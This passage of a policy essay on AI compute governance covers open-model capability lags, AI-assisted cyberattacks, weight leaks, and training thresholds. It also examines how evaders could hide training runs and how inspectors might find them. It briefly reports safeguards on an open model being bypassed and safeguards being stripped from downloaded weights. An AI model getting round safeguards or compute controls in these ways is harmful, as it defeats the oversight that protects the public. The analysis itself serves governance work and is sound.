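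Users' votes may give the most realistic figure. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the scores suggest. The lag may also have grown since 2025, because frontier models now do long tasks as agents. Long tasks need more working memory, which leaves less room for weights. At 20,000 tokens, a typical length for some reasoning models even in 2025, working memory alone would take 15 gigabytes. Suvarna and colleagues' results on command-line tasks also point to a wide gap in agent work.

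### What small models are good enough for

Many crimes don't require a frontier model. Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND research institute, argues in *Small models, big threats* that rules based on compute overlook models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri took more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and averaged each one's scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model averaged 52 per cent.

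Puri then estimated how much computing one attacker would need for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. Each estimate was based on a real case; the one for disinformation used a network of automated accounts that put out some 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, measured the computing each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range. Ten V100s would have covered the top of the range for each campaign, and Puri found that ten could be bought second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

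This shows that an attacker could afford to produce the material, but not that it would fool anyone. Puri relies on other researchers' experiments for that. In one, open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people recognised faked faces and synthetic voices only about 60 per cent of the time. The evidence on targeted email fraud is weaker because the experiment used Claude 3.5, a commercial model. Puri applies the result to small models on the grounds that several open ones have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes.

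Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned the models to do well on the leaderboard's tests. Most of the data also date from about May 2025 or earlier. Small models have improved since then, so Puri's conclusion is probably too cautious for these crimes.

Lowering a compute threshold would not solve this problem, because a threshold low enough to stop the fraud would stop a great deal of normal business and research too. Puri also measured ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls, and each took more computing than any of the criminal campaigns.

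### Open models and cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a better test of the inheritance argument because the newest models can do things in this area that older ones can't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both open and frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

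AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. A long attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it matched.

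AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, as TechInformed reported.

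The gap in that skill soon narrowed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic, where they work, had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

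Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this finding, but Epoch AI's work supports it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates GLM-5.3 as equal to the closed models of half a year earlier.

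On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

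Resold access gives a criminal the newest commercial model with no lag, but the company that runs it can close the account once it notices. No one can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded. AISI points out that people can remove the safeguards from open models and run them on private systems that no one else can monitor, so a release creates a lasting risk of misuse.

There is much less evidence about terrorists. Some have used AI models to help prepare real plots, but the public record comes mainly from arrests and trials, which follow months or years later. Terrorist groups have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. A private copy of an open model is all three, so they would lose little if the most advanced models stopped improving.

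### Theft and leaks

The best closed models reach small groups only if someone steals or leaks the weights. Weights can leak easily, and in two cases they did so without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared privately.

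Newer frontier models have better protection, but outsiders can't tell how good it is. Companies publish little about their defences, partly because the details would help attackers. In 2024, researchers at RAND described five levels of security for model weights, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop the most capable states. The researchers thought the highest level would take years to reach. In 2025, Anthropic adopted measures meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated states.

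A small group is much less likely than a state to steal weights from a well-defended company. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the model to itself, so the main danger is that small groups get the weights through a second leak or from an insider who wants them to be public. Barnett also raises the possibility that a developer would secretly keep a copy of a model it had agreed to give up.

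A training limit would make stealing models more rewarding. Today a stolen model loses most of its advantage within a year, because developers of open models catch up. If nobody could train a better one, the best models from before the limit would stay valuable for much longer. Companies would have to protect them for as long as the limit lasted, though they would have no new ones to protect.

### What governments can still prevent

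Barnett's answer is to set the limit before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, so that inspectors would need to monitor only training. But if the limit came even one training run too late, governments would have to try to contain a model they couldn't prove had been deleted.

A second option is to stop developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A would do above a certain level of capability. This would cut off small groups' main source of models, even if large developers kept training. It would also end much of what people value in open models, such as the freedom to run them privately and adapt them. It would not affect copies already in circulation, and a leak could still have the same effect as a release.

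Such a ban would also need China's agreement. The American government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. By Raschka's figures, a ban on American companies alone would not have changed the best model available to download that December, because the leading Chinese model was almost three months ahead of Amazon's.

Governments can also restrict who may use a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the government's powers over new models as a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal could take effect quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic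 or its partners controlled. It could not remove answers customers had already saved, including any they meant to use for distillation. The same order would be useless against weights people had downloaded.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Their head start lasted about five months. A limit that also covered Z.ai might have made that head start much longer if it had taken effect before Z.ai trained GLM-5.3.

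## Fine-tuning, longer reasoning and rented computing

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can get more out of it without a large training run. They can train it a little further, give it longer to work on each problem, or run many copies at once. Cloud companies will rent them the chips by the hour. Most proposed training limits only partly cover further training, and they barely restrict running a finished model.

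### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples takes little compute. The model keeps the same number of parameters, so by the rule of six the extra compute is proportional to the extra tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on another 100 billion tokens would add 0.6 per cent to the compute used to train it.

Reinforcement learning can take far more computing, because the model produces its own training material. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers use this to teach models to reason at length and to work as agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large run by the Chinese company Xiaomi. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt averaged more than 100,000 tokens. The larger of two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on a coding test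 over the run. Generating the attempts accounted for 44 per cent of the cost and grading them for 13 per cent. More than half of the cost was therefore for inference, which makes such training harder for an inspector to tell from ordinary use of a model.

Small runs are still cheap. *RLPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a nine-billion-parameter model to write better prompts for other models. Each run took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 chips. Even at $5 an hour per chip, a run would cost at most $350.

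Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute at the frontier than it once did. It was still a small fraction of total training cost when OpenAI built its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Some companies have since gone much further. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the original model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For the next version, Composer 2.5, which started from the same model, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85 per cent. If these shares refer to FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor's further training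 took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. At October 2026 rental prices, that would cost at least $33 million and $62 million respectively, so a small group could not do the same.

### How thresholds count further training

Any rule on reinforcement learning has to state which operations count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes three steps in its estimates: generating the attempts, running them through a reference model for comparison, and updating the weights. Per parameter and token, the first two steps take about two operations each and the third takes six, so a regulator who counted only the updates would miss 40% of the total. The EU avoids this undercount by including all the computation used to improve a model before deployment.

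When a company fine-tunes its own model, the EU adds the compute to that model's running total. When someone else fine-tunes it, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) make them responsible for the model as a "provider" only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A third of Kimi K2.5's compute is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $3.7 million at October prices, so a group with $3 million would stay just under the threshold. Composer 2 would be at about nine times the threshold.

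The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore be stricter for people who modify large models. But a relative threshold is highest for the models that took the most compute to train. Anyone could spend about $24 million on further training of Llama 3.1 405B before crossing it.

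If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Reaching the second threshold costs only about $63,000, so it could apply to a small group.

Modifications that cross the threshold are allowed, but the modifier must document the changes and the new training data. The modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties only if the original model was subject to them. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would cross the threshold yet. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

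California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill would have treated a covered model as a new one once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $57 million. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid further training above 10²³ FLOP, a limit 300 times lower.

Even that ceiling allows $190,000 worth of improvement, so whoever limits original training runs has to set the limit low enough to allow for it. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could make it so by modifying it, even if it is harmless when its developer finishes it.

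### Longer reasoning and many copies

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they can write out more intermediate steps. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when the model used 100 times as much computing to answer, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

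In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord infers from an OpenAI chart that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Performance on the chart rises about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so matching one 100-fold increase in inference takes two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI accepts the general point but doubts the number, because OpenAI left the figures off the compute axis, the chart has few data points, and a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply in smaller experiments.

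The UK's AI Security Institute tested the effect more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave up to 12 frontier models between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven sets of tasks, which was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance for the five sets outside cybersecurity. Models could also try again after submitting an answer. Scores kept rising well past the usual allowance on research mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work, and larger allowances also helped on cyberattacks. The gains were weaker on some other tasks.

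A test that allows a model only a little reasoning can therefore make it look less capable than it is. If a government approved a model based on such a test, users who let it reason for longer might be able to do things the testers never saw. A training limit would not apply, because the model would not have been trained any further.

However, more inference does not fully make up for an older model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. If a training limit stopped new models, users could spend more on the old ones, but there would probably be problems those models could not solve at any reasonable price.

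The same number of tokens can also be used to run many separate attempts in parallel. This helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering and hacking, where the model has to keep working in the same computer environment. A group attacking a network would therefore often do better to let one copy work for a long time than to start many short attempts.

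Almost anyone can afford short bursts of this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists a price of $0.50 per million tokens that the model reads and $2.50 per million that it writes. At those prices, a 100-million-token attempt costs between $50 and $250, depending on the mix of tokens read and written.

A small group could use rented computing to attack one company's network, but it could not keep thousands of AI agents doing research day and night. A million dollars rents about 42 H100s for a year, while OpenAI was using about 40,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Barnett similarly argues that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, dangerous uses may be possible only on big clusters that inspectors already monitor.

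That protection weakens as prices fall. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability drops five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. At the faster end of Epoch AI's range, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

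A training limit would probably slow this decline but not stop it. Part of the saving comes from new models that reason more concisely, or from small models that developers distil from better, larger ones. But chips would keep getting cheaper, and engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models with less computing.

### What a million dollars buys

Suppose that a small group has $1 million and could spend it on pre-training, fine-tuning or inference. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, it can rent H100s for about 365,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that gives

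365,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

The earlier waiting-time example got 7 × 10²³ from the same sum because it assumed $2 an hour. Both figures may be too high. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training and fine-tuning reach 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed, and that reinforcement learning reaches only 5 to 20 per cent because so much of it is inference.

If the group spends the money on pre-training, it gets one run with about 1.7 times the compute of GPT-3, or a thousandth of Grok 4's. Modern methods would make the model much better than GPT-3, but it would probably still be worse than the small models that Alibaba gives away.

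*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The final run took three weeks on at most 368 B200 GPUs, used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost less than $450,000, so $1 million would pay for two such runs. The model's average score across the team's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, compared with 75.7 for Kimi K3 and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

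This is a best case, because the team chose the tests and many of them cover the legal and tax work it was training the model for. The model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while Kimi K3 scored 66.8. The whole project also cost about $40 million, including staff, data and earlier experiments. A group with $1 million could pay for the final run but not for working out how to do it. But Chen and colleagues offer their method as a blueprint for other institutions, and a group that copied it would save much of that cost.

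Finally, the group could run the model unchanged. A long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46 in the AI Security Institute's tests. At that price, $1 million would pay for more than 20,000 attempts, all using capabilities that Z.ai had already paid to train into the model.

| Use of $1 million | What it buys | Under MIRI's draft | Under the EU's rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | One run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | Documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, if the group sells the model in Europe |
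| Fine-tuning | Two runs like Thomson Reuters' | Banned, at 4.6 times the ceiling per run | Probably none |
| Inference | More than 20,000 long attempts | Allowed, but any cluster above 16 H100s must be in a declared facility | None |

The entry for fine-tuning in Europe depends on how much compute Alibaba used to train the original model. Thomson Reuters' run would exceed a third of that compute only if Alibaba used less than 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of six, Alibaba would have to have trained it on fewer than 14 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 18 trillion for an earlier generation of much smaller models.

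Pre-training is the worst of these ways for a small group to spend money on computing, yet it is the only one that brings duties in Europe. MIRI's draft is much stricter about fine-tuning than the European rules are. Neither does much to limit inference on a model that is already public, and Barnett's version of the MIRI plan deliberately permits it.

### Renting instead of owning

None of this requires the group to own chips. At 2025 prices, $1 million would have bought about 32 H100s, while the same money rents 500 for a month. The group would not need to manage the rented chips either. Cursor did its work on Kimi K2.5 through a hosted training and inference service run by Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). *RLPE* used five chips rented from the same company.

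Renting gives small groups more computing in a short time than they could buy, but some advocates of limits still prefer it to sales. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres where inspectors could find them, and people could still use them from anywhere. A cloud company can also cut off a customer quickly, whereas a government would have to find a sold chip before recovering it. But a few companies would then control, and could watch, much of what everyone else does with AI. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power among the risks of governing compute.

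Cloud companies already collect much of the information a regulator would want. For billing and fraud detection, they record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates using these records as possible today, but the records don't reliably link a rental to a person and a purpose. Rules like those that make banks verify who their customers are would require cloud companies to check a customer's identity, its real owners and its stated reason for renting.

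The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Ansari treats it as a precedent. The US government has also proposed rules to stop foreign buyers who are barred from importing advanced chips from renting them instead. Ansari classes customer checks as feasible in the near term, meaning they need more development but no new research. For now, Europe's compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves.

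Ansari describes a design by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A warning at half that level would come at 350,000 hours, just before the group in the example had spent its $1 million. A warning at 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, would come after 7,000 hours and $19,000 of spending, and would flag a great many ordinary businesses.

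Customers can get around such a system by dividing their work among several cloud companies or countries, since each company sees only its own part. Ansari regards this as the main difficulty. Fixing it would require the companies to share records. Inference is easy to divide because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, but a single training run is harder to divide because the chips have to keep exchanging updates over whatever network connects them.

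## Training spread over many small sites

A developer who wanted to break a training limit could try to split one large run among many small, unregistered sites. Until recently, ordinary internet connections were far too slow for this. Newer methods need much less communication between sites, and open projects have used them to train models with tens of billions of parameters. But these methods don't reduce the number of chips a run needs, so they help a company or state with thousands of chips much more than they help a small group.

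### Training over slow connections

In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, if only home internet connections linked the chips. With an upload speed of 60 million bits a second, and 32 bits per parameter to send and another 32 to receive, one exchange takes

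2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁵ seconds

or about eight days. The run needed some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their changes, update the shared model and repeat. This would cut the 5,000 years of communication to about ten. Sites can also compress what they send, for example by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes an open run across the internet, reports more than 146-fold compression. In principle, that would cut the ten years to less than a month, though nobody has yet combined these savings on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

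The price is wasted computing. While the sites train separately their copies drift apart, and the average of several copies is worse than one model trained together. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, a run on 10,000 sites needs

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a run in one place. Rahman also finds drift to be the largest loss in most cases. In the worst of them it wastes about 85 per cent of the computing, while rare exchanges waste 2 to 10 per cent and compression about 1 per cent.

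Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the computers that generate attempts at a task exchange little data with one another. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a further-trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. A ceiling on further training, like the 10²³ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, would therefore be harder to enforce by watching large clusters than a ceiling on pre-training.

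### What open projects have trained

The largest known run of this kind by compute is still Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Training the 72.7-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that more than 70 independent participants supplied chips in return for cryptocurrency. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

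Each participant ran a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips rather than a home computer, although BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers, describes the participants as using home internet connections. Such a server has about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so MIRI's draft would have required every participant to register. The compute used for the whole run rents for about $900,000 at October 2026 prices, so a small group with $3 million could have paid for three such runs in an ordinary data centre.

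Some later projects sound larger but used less compute. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early run on a 100-billion-parameter model, which reached about 65 per cent of the speed of a data centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. The run used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the efficiency Cruz reports, these would need more than three years to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

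Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of training on home computers. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the rule of six, that is 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. About 19 H100s in a data centre could have done the same work in the same time.

After Covenant-72B's developers left in April, the remaining participants announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. No finished run of that size is publicly known. The network, now called Teutonic, has since released a lower-profile research model built by choosing among competing versions.

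According to Epoch AI, the compute used in training runs on open networks has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, open networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would struggle to recruit enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from these two cases that runs on open networks could grow 50- to 5,000-fold from their 2025 size.

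Growth in 2026 seems to have fallen behind the trend of twentyfold a year. At that rate, someone would have finished a run about nine times the size of Covenant-72B by December, but no such run is publicly known.

### Companies, volunteers and small groups

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between a company that links its own data centres and a network of volunteers who pool their computers. Both train one model in many places, but they pose different problems for governments.

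A company's linked data centres are easy to find. Microsoft and Google are each building gigawatt-scale sites, joined by dedicated fibre-optic cables, that they could use for a single run. A regulator who knew that one company owned a group of linked sites could add up their compute.

A volunteer network may have no owner whom a government could inspect or fine. When Covenant-72B's developers left, other participants restarted the network from its published code. However, a network that recruits strangers has to advertise, so the authorities would hear of it, and a legal ban would deter many contributors. Training a frontier model would also take an enormous number of them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that one model would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Even with good graphics cards, matching Grok 4's compute in 40 days would take more than six million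 contributors at Pluralis-8B's rate per contributor.

Enforcement is harder when a single organisation secretly owns many small sites. The organisation would need at least as many chips as it would in one building, and usually more. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much over an ordinary internet connection as in one place. Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold from unregistered sites, with hardware costing about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

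The last figure is very uncertain, because the simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) adjusted the simulator, assumed faster connections and estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need far fewer sites. So a large secret run may be much cheaper than Rahman suggests.

A small group could afford the first of these sums, but it would be taking a serious legal risk to train a model that would probably be worse than ones it could download. A company or a state with hundreds of millions of dollars could use the same methods to train a model that nobody has released, and small groups might then get it if it leaked.

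### Memory limits, registers and informants

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who are not breaking the rules.

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
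| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to find training sites because most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes. A site using these methods needs no more bandwidth than an ordinary American household has. Slowing everyone's connection would hinder evaders more than monitoring would, but governments would have to cut speeds far below what people now expect at home.

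A memory limit restricts the size of the model a site can train with DiLoCo, because each site has to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra numbers that training requires. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a rule that counts only speed lets a small site hold a large model. In May 2026 Rahman proposed closing this gap with a limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s, and MIRI's draft now includes that limit.

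The memory limit would shrink the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader could train the smaller model on more data, but each addition would help less. The evader could instead split each copy of the model between sites, but the sites would then have to communicate much more. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half, and that an evader would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

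A chip register is especially useful here because a scattered run needs more chips than a concentrated one. If the register covers most of the world's chips, it is hard to gather that many without leaving a gap in the records. But the register would miss many chips sold before it began, and newer training methods can use those chips alongside registered ones.

Every extra site also needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might reveal the operation. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report violations of chip export rules, and Rahman wants a similar programme for illegal training runs. Rewards would probably work less well against a small group, because a few friends with one or two sites would need little outside help and might all believe in what they were doing.

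Inspectors would need some idea of where to look, but finding one site may help them locate the others. They would have to visit several suspected sites at the same time, because the newest methods let a training run continue after losing some of its sites. Rival states have accepted something like this before. The United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022.

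### Finding small sites from their electricity use

Electricity records could narrow the search. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. That practically rules out hiding one in a home. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most businesses use much less power at night. A training site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six used power as steadily as a training site does, so a site with its own meter would be easy to pick out.

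Utilities have detected hidden electricity use at many small sites before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the readings on customers' meters.

It is harder to find a site that shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that a site could escape notice if the business used at least five times as much power, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site. Inspectors could visit some of them at random. If H customers could be hosts, K of them are, and inspectors visit n, then the chance of missing every site is about

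(1 − n/H)^K

Setting this to 5 per cent, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site, gives

n = H × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

Parshall spreads the visits over two years, the longest that a secret run would be worth continuing if a treaty had slowed other progress. The first row below applies the same method to MIRI's limit, and the other rows give Parshall's results for an evader with no memory limit.

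| Secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so catching the larger runs through random inspection looks manageable, but catching a run just over MIRI's limit does not. Random inspection works worst against the runs a small group could afford, although those are also the least dangerous.

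A 95 per cent chance may not be enough to deter someone who expects a great deal from success. A rational evader goes ahead if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

so if the gain is worth more than 19 times the penalty, even 95 per cent is too low. Raising the target to 99 per cent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections.

These counts also assume that inspectors never overlook a site and that electricity records reveal every site too large for its host to hide. Parshall tested the second assumption on records from 804 meters by adding the load of a training site to each and flagging any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20 per cent for six months. Among customers using one to five times as much power as the site, this simple test missed 17 to 26 per cent of sites. Missing that many roughly doubles the number of random inspections needed. If inspectors also overlook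 the site on half their visits to the right building, a run on many sites needs about four times as many inspections. The test also flagged 17 of the meters when no site had been added, a rate that would produce about 20,000 false alarms across the 943,000 buildings.

More frequent electricity readings can reveal more than monthly bills. Training draws power in a regular pulse because the chips run heavy computations during each step and then do less while they exchange data. Parshall added recordings of real training jobs to electricity data from the California Institute of Technology, measured at a building, at part of the campus network and at the campus's main supply. Parshall used one week of data to train a detector on the normal pattern, another week to set its alarm level, and the next two weeks to test it.

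The results depended heavily on the wiring. Commercial buildings usually receive power on three live wires. When a 16-chip site drew power from only one, the detector found the pulse in every hour at the building and on the campus network, and also at the main supply with suitable settings. When the site drew equally from all three, the pulse mostly disappeared among other loads. A second detector looked for jumps in demand when a site switched on. At the building, it detected 98 to 100 per cent of them, with at most 2.5 false alarms a week. On the campus network, it detected 18 to 24 per cent in two seasons but did no better than chance in winter. At the main supply, it never did better than chance.

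False alarms are the main obstacle to using the pulse detector across a country. Parshall set it to raise about one false alarm a day per power line, but in a few tests it raised 7 to 13 times as many. Even at one a day, the 200,000 lines that carry power to American neighbourhoods would produce six million false alarms a month. A national system would need a rate roughly ten million times lower. For now, the detector would be more useful for checking a building that inspectors already suspect.

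The evidence is also narrow. It comes mostly from one campus, and none of the recorded jobs was a pre-training run. Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices reporting these tests. Nobody has measured how well the detector works when someone tries to disguise the pulse. The approach depends on honest meter readings and does not cover sites that generate their own power. It could help a government find private evaders at home, but a state hiding its own project could falsify the records.

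## Smuggled chips and hidden data centres

How hard inspectors would have to search depends on how many chips are missing. The best evidence comes from the large trade in advanced AI chips that smugglers have built with China despite American export controls.

### How many chips got through

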